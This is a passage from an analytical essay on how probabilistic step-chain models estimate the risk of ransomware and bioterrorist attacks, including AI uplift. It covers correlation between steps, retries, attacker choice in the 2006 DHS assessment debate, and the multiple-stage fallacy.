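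The cyber numbers in the paper do not meet their definition. Anterola and colleagues took the values for intrusions into large companies from SaferAI's ransomware model, which formally conditions each step only on the previous one. They use the same five values, from 0.60 for initial access to 0.90 for collection, for less capable ransomware gangs that attack small companies, which is consistent with their statement that the values do not depend on the attacker's skill.

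For biology, they propose to estimate each stage separately for each tier of attacker, from novices to state programmes. They argue that this absorbs the correlation that arises because a team with the practical skill to pass one laboratory stage is more likely to pass the next. How much it absorbs depends on how similar the attackers within a tier are. If two tiers separated the skilled from the unskilled perfectly, an analyst could multiply plain averages within each tier and get 29.5%. Suppose instead that one tier is 80% skilled and the other 80% unskilled. The averages per step are then 0.74 and 0.26, and the result is

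(0.74⁵ + 0.26⁵) / 2 = 0.11

This is much closer to the true figure than 3.1%, but still well under half of it. To close the gap, experts would have to condition their estimates on earlier success within each tier. Anterola and colleagues later list whether experts' estimates capture the dependence between stages as an unresolved question.

SaferAI's step probabilities for human gangs without AI multiply to 8.4% for an intrusion that Claude Mythos Preview completed in 60% of tests. Neglected correlation between steps might explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the two figures describe different attackers. The test also gave the model a fixed way in, and leaving out initial access raises the product to 14%. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from dependence.

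### When success makes the next step harder

In all these cases, success at one step was a sign that the next would succeed too. Dependence can also be negative. An intruder who breaks in noisily has passed the first step but may have alerted the company. The SaferAI team cites figures from the security company Barracuda, which detected 44% of the ransomware attacks it identified in 2024 through lateral movement. A gang that succeeds in spreading through a network may therefore lose its access by doing so.

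Suppose that each step an attacker passes in the five-step example has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, and that an alarm makes the attacker fail the next step. To succeed, an attacker must pass all five steps without setting off an alarm at any of the first four. The probability of success falls to 0.295 × 0.8⁴, or 12.1%, which is still almost four times the 3.1% from multiplying the averages. If the chance of an alarm were about 43% per step, the positive and negative dependence would cancel out, and multiplying the averages would give the right answer by coincidence.

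The effect also depends on which attackers set off the alarms. If only unskilled attackers do, the total stays at 29.5%, because those attackers almost never succeed. Skilled attackers probably set off fewer alarms than unskilled ones, which would make negative dependence less important than the average alarm rate suggests.

Tests of separate steps can easily miss this problem. If testers start an AI agent inside a network where no alarm has gone off, they measure its chance of success after an undetected entry. Real intruders may arrive with defenders already looking for them, so the test can overstate that chance. It can also understate it, as the earlier discussion of Bayesian networks showed, because real intruders tend to get into poorly defended networks. Testers can't tell from the result which error is larger.

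### Partial success

A model with yes-or-no steps counts a partial success, such as a noisy entry, the same as a quiet one. Murray and colleagues give the example of attackers who leave identifying information behind when they enter. They can continue the attack, but hiding later becomes harder. The product of the step probabilities is still correct if each probability is a correct average over quiet and noisy successes. To estimate that average, the expert has to work out what share of the attackers who have come this far were noisy, and that share changes from step to step.

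An analyst could instead give each step three outcomes: failure, noisy success and quiet success. The expert would then estimate four probabilities per step instead of one: the chances of noisy and of quiet success for attackers whose previous step was noisy, and the same two chances for those whose previous step was quiet.

Yes-or-no steps also leave out harm from attacks that only partly succeed. In the ransomware model, an attack succeeds only if the gang both steals data and encrypts the company's files. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a group once known for doing both, increasingly just steals data. Under their baseline probabilities, about 1.6% of attempts would steal the data but fail to encrypt the files. Another 2.0% would encrypt the files without stealing data, if failing to steal data left the chance of encryption unchanged. The model assigns no damage to either outcome,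 although together they are more than half as common as full success, at 6.4%.

If each of these partial successes did half the damage of a full one, they would add about $28 million a year to the model's $102 million. The true figure could be smaller, because a gang that fails to steal data has probably met a better-defended company and is less likely to encrypt its files. The model's estimate of the damage per full success may also be too low, because the team took recovery costs from a survey that they acknowledge may mix complete attacks with partial ones.

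### Ways to allow for dependence

An analyst can allow for dependence in several ways, which need different amounts of information. The table applies them to the original five-step example, without alarms. The copula and beta-factor results assume that the analyst knows the average for each step and that attackers pass both steps in any given pair 41% of the time.

| Method | What the analyst must estimate | Result (true figure: 29.5%) |
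|---|---|---|
| Common-cause node | Share of skilled attackers, and each group's chance at each step | 29.5% |
| Copula | Average for each step, and correlation between steps | about 32% |
| Beta-factor model | Average for each step, and share of successes with a common cause | 39% |
| Bounds from averages | Average for each step | 0% to 50% |
| Bounds from the first step | Average for step 1, and chance at each other step given success at step 1 | 14% to 41% |
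| Fully conditional questions | Chance at each step given success at all earlier ones | 29.5% |

The most direct remedy is to add a common-cause node for skill, with arrows to every step that skill affects. Murray and colleagues describe this option in their methodology but left it out of their cyber models for simplicity. Separate answers for two levels of skill would have required each human expert to give 300 numbers per round instead of 200. Narrowing the scenario achieves part of the same result without a new node. The ransomware model, for example, specifies the size of the gang and of the company, which removes much of the variation in skill and defences.

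If the analyst can't identify the common cause, Murray and colleagues suggest a copula, a function that links several probabilities while leaving each one unchanged. The Gaussian copula, the most familiar type, gives about 32% in the example, which is close to the true value. Another type with the same pairwise correlations could give a different result, because those correlations don't determine how often all five steps succeed. Touzet and colleagues mention combining copulas with Markov chains, in which each step depends on the last. A Markov chain that recorded only whether the last step succeeded would repeat the error of the previous-step shortcut, so it would also have to track the attacker's skill.

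The beta-factor model comes from nuclear safety, where engineers worry that one cause will disable several backup systems together. Suppose a plant has two pumps that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail together in one case in 10,000. The beta factor is the fraction of each pump's failures that come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood. If that fraction is a tenth, both pumps fail together in slightly more than one case in 1,000.

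An attack step succeeds when a defence fails, so the same reasoning applies. Let c be the probability that a shared cause defeats all the defences at once, and q the probability of passing each step otherwise. For five steps,

P(all five succeed) = c + (1 − c) × q⁵

If a tenth of the successes at each step come from the shared cause, c is 0.05 and the result is 7.3%, more than twice the 3.1% from independence. To match the pairs of steps in the example, c must be 0.39 and q 0.18, which gives 39%. This is too high because the model assumes that the shared cause defeats every defence, whereas even a skilled attacker in the example can fail at any step. The model's advantage is that it needs only one extra number. Nuclear engineers have more detailed versions in which a shared cause can defeat only some of the defences.

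The probability of a complete attack can be bounded without any assumption about dependence. The attack can't be more likely than its least likely step, and it can't be less likely than 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed together between 75% and 95% of the time. For five steps at 50%, the range is 0% to 50%, which is too wide to be useful. The range is also too wide for the nine steps of the ransomware model if one treats their values as plain averages. The upper bound is more useful when one step is very hard. If only 1% of groups could produce a biological agent, no dependence between stages could raise the chance of a complete attack above 1%.

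A few conditional questions can narrow the range a great deal. In the five-step example, 50,000 people pass the first step, and 18% of them fail each later step. The fewest people pass all five steps if nobody fails more than one, because the four later steps then remove 72% of the 50,000 and leave 14,000. The most people pass if the same 18% fail every later step, which leaves 41,000. The true probability is therefore between 14% and 41%, which rules out the 3.1%.

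The easiest full remedy is to state in each question which steps have already succeeded. The organisers would ask how likely a gang is to spread through a small company's network once it has entered the network, run its code, gained an administrator's control and mapped the machines. They would also say whether anyone has noticed the gang. The SaferAI team did something similar for initial access, where the baseline applies only to companies in which the gang has already found a vulnerable system.

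Even if experts can easily imagine that the earlier steps succeeded, they may still answer for an average gang. The organisers can check for this by asking about each step twice, once for all gangs that attempt it and once for those that have passed every earlier step. In the five-step example, the answers for the last step should be 50% and 90%. If an expert answers 50% both times, the organisers can ask whether they overlooked the condition or believe that success at the earlier steps carries no information about the gang or its victim.

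## Attackers who retry, switch routes and choose their targets

A step chain describes one attempt along one route. Real attackers who fail at a step can try it again, look for a way round it or move on to an easier victim. Take an attack with five steps, each of which succeeds half the time, independently of the others. A single attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time. An attacker who goes through the whole chain up to three times succeeds with probability

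1 − (1 − 0.03125)³ = 0.091

or 9.1%. If the attacker can instead make three tries at each step without losing earlier progress, the probability of passing a step is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the probability of passing all five is 0.875⁵, or 51%.

Keeping earlier progress takes little extra work. An attacker who must start again after each failure makes 5.6 tries at individual steps on average, and one who stays in place makes 6.8. Defenders therefore gain a lot by throwing intruders out when a step fails. If they only cut each try's chance of success from 50% to 40%, an attacker with three tries at each step still completes the attack 30% of the time.

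### When another try helps less

Those figures assume that each try is independent, but a try often fails for a reason that is still there the next time. Suppose each step is easy at half of all companies, where a try succeeds 80% of the time, and hard at the other half, where it succeeds 20% of the time. A gang that has just failed is probably at a company where the step is hard, so its second try works only 32% of the time and, if that fails, its third works 24% of the time. Three tries now get it past the step 74% of the time instead of 87.5%. If the difficulty of each step is independent of the others, the gang passes all five 22% of the time instead of 51%. In the extreme case, each step at a given company either always works or never does, so retrying adds nothing and the chance of passing all five stays at 3.1%.

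A failed try can also expose the attacker. If each failure has a 50% chance of ending the whole attack, an attacker who gets up to three tries at each step will pass a given step 66% of the time and all five steps 12% of the time.

AI lets attackers afford more tries. Suppose a step has a 1% chance of working on each try, and each try costs a gang $500 in a person's time or $5 with an AI agent. For $500 the gang can run the agent 100 times, and if the tries are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That independence is doubtful, since 100 runs of one AI model may repeat the same mistake. A company is also likely to notice 100 noisy tries against it. Cheap labour helps most where failures go undetected and the agent can vary its approach, for example by practising on its own copy of the victim's software.

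In SaferAI's ransomware model, an attack on another company counts as a new attempt, so the step probabilities have to account for repeated tries inside one company. An expert who gives privilege escalation a 70% chance of success is therefore also guessing how long the gang will keep trying. If AI agents make it easier to keep trying, that probability should rise even if the agents are no more skilled than the people they replace.

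Cheap labour matters less for biological attacks, because the physical stages of each attempt take time and materials. A first attack would also change the odds of a second. The US National Research Council concluded in 2008 that every assumption and number in a bioterrorism risk assessment would change after one attack, so the old analysis would no longer apply.

### Picking the easiest victim

Attackers can also improve their odds by choosing a weak target before their first try. Suppose a gang's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 20% across companies. If it attacks a company at random, it succeeds 10% of the time. If it inspects four companies and attacks the weakest, it succeeds 16% of the time, and if it inspects nine, 18%. An AI system that lets the gang inspect nine companies with little effort therefore nearly doubles its success rate, even though no company has become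 easier to attack.

Attackers can also raise their success rate by waiting for a good moment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some minimum. A patient attacker sets a high minimum, attacks rarely and usually succeeds. The probability of success "given an attack" therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, and an expert who doesn't know how patient the attacker is lacks information needed to estimate it.

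### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2008, an assessment of bioterrorism became the subject of a public dispute about how risk models should represent an attacker's choices. President George W. Bush had ordered regular assessments in 2004, and the Department of Homeland Security finished the first in January 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with them.

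The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the model's event tree, which had 17 stages, from choosing a target and an agent through acquisition, production, transport and attack to the official response. The terrorists made a choice at 12 of the stages, and the authorities might detect or stop them at the other five.

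Experts supplied the probabilities for both kinds of stage, including how likely the authorities were to intercept the terrorists and how likely the terrorists were to choose each of eight types of target. Because the experts were unsure, they gave a range for each probability instead of a single value. For each agent, a computer drew 500 full sets of probabilities from the ranges and calculated the distribution of deaths for each set. The analysts then weighted each agent's result by the probability that terrorists would choose that agent. Many paths ended early because the terrorists failed or the authorities caught them, but the largest tree still had 192,928 scenarios.

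The department asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) found the work mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety, but warned that event trees had not been designed for adversaries who react to defences or to their own early failures.

In its final report, a year later, the National Research Council advised the government not to use the assessment at all. It objected mainly that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes or pump failures, when terrorists can look for the weakest target. The Council wrote that the probability that an adversary takes a particular course "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended models in which terrorists observe American defences and then do whatever best serves their aims.

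The committee also objected that the department had scaled its results so that the risks of all 28 agents added up to 1, which hid whether the total was large or small. It considered the ranges unnecessary because single average probabilities would have given the same expected deaths. That is true if the uncertainties at different stages are independent, but the department used ranges to show how uncertain the ranking was, which single values can't do.

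### Letting the attacker choose

Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, restated the case with four of its other members in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that multiplying many small probabilities for an attacker's choices makes every threat look minor. Before September 11, 2001, they write, experts would have given low probabilities both to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and to its choosing aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

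The argument is only partly right. Dividing an attack among many options makes each one look unlikely, but it doesn't shrink the total, because the probabilities of all the terrorists' options have to add up to 1. Eight types of target and 28 agents make 224 combinations. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.4%, but together they would still cover every attack. The real problem is that an event tree averages over good and bad plans, even though a capable attacker picks a good one.

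A decision tree handles this with two kinds of node. At a chance node, the analyst averages the consequences of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. At a decision node, the analyst follows the branch that is best for whoever is choosing. The analyst starts at the ends of the tree and works backward, so each choice accounts for everything that could follow from it.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* lists four changes that would turn the 2006 event tree into a decision tree:

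- Make each terrorist choice a decision node that maximises expected damage.
- Replace the ranges with single probabilities.
- Remove the stages for how often terrorists attack and whether they attack again.
- Use a simpler model of the consequences.

American countermeasures remain chance nodes, because the terrorists are uncertain about them.

An invented example with three attack plans shows how this can change a ranking.

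| Plan | Experts' probability that attackers choose it | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths if chosen | Contribution to event tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |

The event tree ranks plan B as the greatest risk and gives 140 expected deaths per attack. In the decision tree, the attacker chooses plan C, so the expected deaths are 500 and the other two plans contribute nothing.

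The best defence also differs between the trees. If the government could reduce the chance of success by four-fifths for only one plan, the event tree would favour protecting B, which prevents 48 expected deaths, compared with 40 for C and 24 for A. But protecting B has no effect on an attacker who was going to choose C. Protecting C would reduce the expected deaths from that plan from 500 to 100, so the attacker would switch to B, which has 200 expected deaths. This switch is called displacement. Protecting C would still prevent 300 expected deaths, but it would prevent 400 without displacement.

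A second model from the 2008 report adds the government's own decisions. The government chooses a defence d, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack a, and the government then responds with whatever mitigation m it has prepared. If D is the expected damage before mitigation and M is the damage that mitigation prevents, the government is looking for

min over d, max over a, min over m of [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)]

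Under this model, the defender chooses the defence that minimises the damage from the attacker's best attack. In the example, with no mitigation available, the defender protects C, which leaves 200 expected deaths. The National Academies describe the model as very conservative because it prepares for the worst attack the adversary could make.

Parnell and two colleagues at the US Military Academy later compared a model of this type with standard probabilistic analysis. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) quotes his conclusion that treating adversaries' decisions as chance events "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk". The three researchers would still use probabilities for attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of attacks.

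### The case for event trees

The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) rejects most of the criticism. The department says its intelligence analysts considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they estimated the probabilities. A node drawn as chance could therefore still reflect a reasoned choice. The department also says one committee member defended this view at a meeting.

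The department also considers it unrealistic to assume that attackers maximise expected deaths. To choose plan C, an attacker has to know that it has the highest expected death toll. The US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, even with models it had developed over a decade, and terrorists would know less. A realistic decision tree would need the consequences that terrorists expect, which are harder to discover than their actions.

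The committee claimed that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results. The department admitted one error, in a formula for repeated attacks, but said it did not affect the published ranking, because the formula changed only the overall frequency of attacks and the ranking was relative.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend event trees at greater length. (Bennett had managed the 2006 assessment, so both sides were partly defending their own models.) Ezell and colleagues argue that all probabilities, including those of attack, depend on what the analyst currently knows. Experts can estimate what terrorists will do given today's defences, then estimate again when the defences change. They recommend showing the new estimates beside the old ones, because analysts can seldom tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence.

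They also think numbers are clearer than the words intelligence agencies often use. In 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of its writers later asked the others what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The right choice of model depends on its purpose. An appendix to the National Academies report calls the 2006 assessment descriptive and its own model prescriptive, meaning that it recommends how to invest in defences. Experts' informed estimates of attackers' choices may describe today's risk better than a model that assumes attackers never make mistakes. But these estimates are unwieldy for comparing defences, because experts would have to redo them for every defence under consideration. A decision tree recalculates attackers' choices automatically, although its accuracy depends on its assumptions about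 what attackers want and know.

*Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) takes a middle course by assuming that defenders choose their best option but attackers may not. If attackers in the three-plan example are only roughly informed and choose each plan with a probability proportional to its expected deaths, the average is 390 deaths per attack. Protecting C reduces the average to 150. Protecting B, which the event tree recommended, raises it to about 431 because more attackers turn to C, so a defence that works against one plan can increase the total harm.

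### What attackers can find out

Brown (another member of the committee) and Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues that experts can estimate probabilities well and still mislead a defender, because the attacker may learn something after the experts have answered. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who wants only to succeed has two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

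An attacker who can't investigate further will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and switch to A. The table gives the resulting expected deaths. In the last row, the attacker investigates both plans and chooses A if both would work.

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
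|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means defending against both plans, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000.

They also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less risk because they sometimes give up, but in this example the information helps the attacker. An attacker who investigates both plans gives up 28% of the time, when neither would work, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

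This matters for AI because an AI system can advise an attacker on which plan will work. A model of uplift that includes only how much better the attacker performs each step would leave out the benefit of abandoning a bad plan early. If the AI's judgement is poor, however, it could persuade the attacker to drop a plan that would have worked.

Attackers may even read the risk assessment and respond in ways that make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who sees a ranking of five possible attacks and carries out the third, avoiding the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work.

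### Switching routes in models of AI attacks

The same dispute applies to the CHOICE gate, which needs a probability for each of the attacker's routes. An analyst who keeps those probabilities fixed after a defence changes treats the attacker's choice as a random event, as the 2006 assessment did.

In the earlier ransom example, a gang that always used stolen passwords succeeded 7.5% of the time. If the company made stolen passwords useless, a model that fixed the gang's choice of route would put its chance of success at zero. But a gang that switched to the unpatched server would get in 20% of the time and complete the attack with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4%, so the defence would remove a little less than half the risk.

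Restrictions on AI systems can have the same problem. Suppose a gang succeeds 10% of the time without AI, 15% with the best AI model and 13% with a weaker one that anyone can download. Keeping the gang away from the best model lowers its success rate to 13%, which removes only two of the five percentage points that the model added. A developer that compared its model with no AI would credit the restriction with removing all five.

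Displacement can also make uplift look too large. SaferAI estimated its nine scenarios separately. In the ransomware scenario for small companies, the number of gangs rises from 10 to 18 when AI saturates both benchmarks. If some of the eight extra gangs had previously stolen passwords or data, they would commit fewer of those crimes. Adding up the increases across scenarios without subtracting these decreases would overstate the total harm from AI.

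The maximising attacker is a better approximation for ransomware than for bioterrorism. A gang that makes 200 attempts a year soon finds out which methods pay and can copy more successful gangs, so it doesn't need a sophisticated model of consequences. Someone planning a biological attack has almost no such feedback, so the department's objection is much stronger there. An analyst who is unsure can calculate the risk once with fixed choices and once with the attacker always taking the best route. A large gap between the answers would mean that the attacker's behaviour deserves more study than the individual steps.

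### Defenders who respond

SaferAI's models do not include defenders' responses. In the ransomware model, the AI of late 2025 raises the product of the most likely values from 6.4% to 11.0%. To cancel that increase at the lateral movement step alone, companies would have to cut the gang's chance of success there from 70% to about 41%. The model cannot be used to judge how likely such a large improvement is or how long it would take.

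Uneven improvements in defences would reduce harm less than their average suggests. Suppose a gang using AI has a 15% chance of success against each company, and half the companies then improve their defences, which cuts that chance to 5%. If the gang picks victims at random, its success rate falls to 10%. If it can tell which companies have improved, it attacks the others and still succeeds 15% of the time. The improved companies are safer, but the total harm stays the same until the gang runs short of weak targets.

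Estimates that hold defences fixed are most useful for the period just after attackers gain a new capability. To estimate risk over several years, an analyst would have to model how quickly companies fix their weaknesses and how quickly gangs find new ones, and a one-year chain of steps includes neither rate.

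## Does splitting an event into more steps make it look too unlikely?

A step model's estimate can be too low if it leaves out retries, alternative routes or dependence between steps. Some critics go further and argue that the method itself is biased, because an analyst can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, named this charge the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. Someone commits it by listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them and ending up with a small number. Yudkowsky blames three habits:

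- People fail to condition on earlier successes. They estimate each stage for the world they expect, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. Even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.
- People avoid probabilities near one. Middling numbers feel more modest, so every added stage lowers the answer, and someone who already doubts the outcome has a reason to add more.
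- People overlook other routes. If the event can happen without one of the listed stages, the product leaves out part of its probability.

Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid giving high probabilities. They have learned that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they hesitate to say 90% even when a step is nearly certain.

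### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which multiplies to about 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination.

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's estimates of 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance. Yudkowsky suggests that Silver had made those estimates for the weak candidate he expected, not for one who had been winning until March. The market price implied roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident the previous August.

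Silver's failure to condition each stage on the earlier ones explains only part of his error. If he had used 74% for the last two stages together and kept 50% for each of the first four, his forecast would have been 4.6%. In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach that range, he would also have had to raise each of the first four stages to between 61% and 67%.

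One outcome is weak evidence about a forecasting method. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about two of them should happen, and critics will remember those two. Trump's nomination favours a forecast of 12% over one of 2% by six to one, but that ratio compares the individual forecasts rather than the methods used to make them. To judge the method, someone would have to collect many forecasts made by multiplying stages, including the successful ones, and count how often the events happened.

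Another possible explanation for Silver's error is that he discounted the evidence for Trump, which could have led to the same mistake even if he had not listed any stages. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with Silver that he had not built a real statistical model, and adds that the data had long pointed to Trump. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang argues that forecasters could have recognised Trump as a serious contender between July 2015 and January 2016. Silver still put Trump's chances at 12% or 13% in early January, according to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*.

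### How small errors grow

Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give an overall probability of 60%. At 0.90 each, they give 35%. Few experts could say whether 0.95 or 0.90 is right for a step they have never observed, but using the lower value cuts the overall probability by almost half.

Errors grow this much only if they are in the same direction. If each of ten estimates is off by about 10% in a random direction, many of the errors cancel and the product is typically off by about a third. If all ten are 10% too low, the product is 65% too low. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) likewise warn in *Judgmental Decomposition* that two components that are each 20% too high make the result 44% too high. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on a shared tendency to answer too low.

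In SaferAI's ransomware model, four of the nine steps have baseline probabilities of 85% or 90%. Each looks like a small obstacle, but together they reduce the attack's chance of success by 41%. If all four were at the top of the team's ranges, that chance would be 8.9% instead of 6.4%. The team avoided this reduction for reconnaissance and resource development by setting both at 100%.

### Kaufman's defence

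The chain rule always holds, so an answer that is too low must come from probabilities that are too low or from a missing route. People disagree about whether anyone can supply good enough inputs, and Yudkowsky advises against trying.

He called one estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap computers. He also saw only one likely route to revival. He denied looking for reasons to say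 no, since he had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman concedes that imagining a series of surprises is hard, and that people should therefore take predictions made this way less seriously. He also found a mistake in his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone implied a 75% chance of failure. An attack model could go wrong in the same way if each expert lowered the probability of every step a little to allow for unforeseen difficulties.

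A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why it is hard to condition each step on the success of the earlier ones. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that his body would be frozen and stored successfully. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that would also make most later steps more likely. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations at each of about 30 steps. The same difficulty arises in biological attack models, since a group of novices that got through a very hard stage might well include someone with unusual expertise.

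Disagreement among experts makes conditioning even harder. In SaferAI's 2025 trial, one group of experts thought a certain AI would help a gang much more than the other group did. If a gang with this AI succeeded at several early steps, that would be evidence for the more worried group's view. An expert in the less worried group should therefore move toward the other group's estimate for the next step, even if its reasoning doesn't persuade them. Few people are likely to do this when the early successes are only imagined.

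Kaufman gives the example of businesses that estimate what share of potential customers will complete each step toward a purchase and then multiply those shares, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count the people who reach each step, and all of them have completed the earlier steps, so the shares it calculates are automatically conditional on earlier success. Attack models seldom have such counts. The objection to multiplying is therefore strongest when nobody has observed the steps, early success would be surprising, and the same beliefs influence every estimate.

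### Overrating stories and lists

Estimating the whole event directly can make it look too likely, because people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), people read about a woman who resembled a typical feminist. Many judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

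The bias also appears without a story. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), 29 students learned the shares of solid and striped marbles in several boxes, then estimated the probability of drawing a particular type from each of two boxes. Their estimates were too high by 17 to 18 percentage points on average, and about half of the estimates exceeded the probability of one of the two events alone. Most students seemed to take something like a weighted average of the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. For probabilities of 50% and 80%, an average with four-fifths of the weight on the lower number gives 56%, while multiplying gives the correct answer of 40%.

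In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) found similar errors when people judged the chance that three spinners would all land on black. Fewer than half of the participants consistently kept their answer at or below the chance for the least likely spinner, which is the highest it could be. Even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Fischhoff notes that people are bad at combining probabilities, but if they don't split a rare event into parts, they have to judge a very small probability directly, which they also do badly.

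A step model removes part of this dilemma because a computer multiplies the step probabilities. An expert who estimates the whole attack directly, after hearing a convincing account of a gang breaking in, taking control, stealing data and encrypting files, may give it too high a probability. When the direct estimate is higher than the product of the step probabilities, either could be wrong.

Listing alternatives can also inflate an estimate. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) presents evidence that people judge an event more likely when its description names specific possibilities. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". An expert who reads a long list of ways into a company's network may therefore overestimate the chance of entry.

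Tversky and Koehler also found that naming the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability. A step chain is in effect a list of ways an attack can fail, so reading it may make experts more sceptical even before anyone multiplies the step probabilities. This is an extrapolation, because the theory is about how people respond to descriptions, not about multiplying their answers.

An analyst who never assigns a probability below 5% can make an attack look too likely by listing many routes. If an attacker can try ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If the true chance for each route is 1%, the figure is less than 10%. Listing many steps can have the opposite effect when the analyst never assigns a step a probability above 95%.

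### Experiments on splitting a forecast

MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six very large quantities. Direct estimates of the yearly number of American car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while split estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.9. But splitting worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. For yearly immigration from Argentina to the United States, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to 47, because people were as uncertain about the components as about the total.

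These results suggest that splitting an attack into steps helps only if experts know more about the steps than about the whole attack. The results may apply best to quantities such as the yearly number of attempts, since none of the ten quantities in the experiment was a probability.

Splitting improved probability estimates in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, where business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. The students considered a related event and estimated the probabilities that depended on it, and the researchers combined these estimates. The combined estimates were more accurate than direct ones and more consistent when the students repeated the test. But the method combines estimates for alternative cases instead of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of necessary steps, so the result doesn't address Yudkowsky's charge.

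*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a kind of splitting closer to the study of attackers. In April 2019, 96 people were asked whether three public figures would make particular decisions within 30 days, such as whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election. Participants first estimated the probability of each decision directly. They then estimated the decision-maker's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which that person would act.

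About 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once, for example by saying that May's chance of winning was high enough for her to call an election but that she probably wouldn't. Three of the four formulas the researchers tried for combining the two estimates beat the direct forecasts. The fourth did worse. It assumed that decision-makers always act when their chance of success is above the minimum, so it gave almost every event a probability of 0 or 100%.

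The evidence is limited because all 96 participants forecast the same three events. About half of the combined forecasts were still worse than answering 50% every time. One of the successful formulas can only produce numbers between 27% and 73%, so it may have done well partly by making bad guesses less extreme.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* concludes that the evidence both for and against multiplying step probabilities is weak. It quotes a 2006 review's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire the forecaster. Fatigue is a concern for SaferAI's method, which required 200 numbers from each expert in each round. The article proposes a trial in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts and are randomly assigned to split or not split each one. This could reveal a large bias for fairly common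 events, but 70 forecasts would be far too few for events with a probability of 1% or 2%.

### How finely to split an attack

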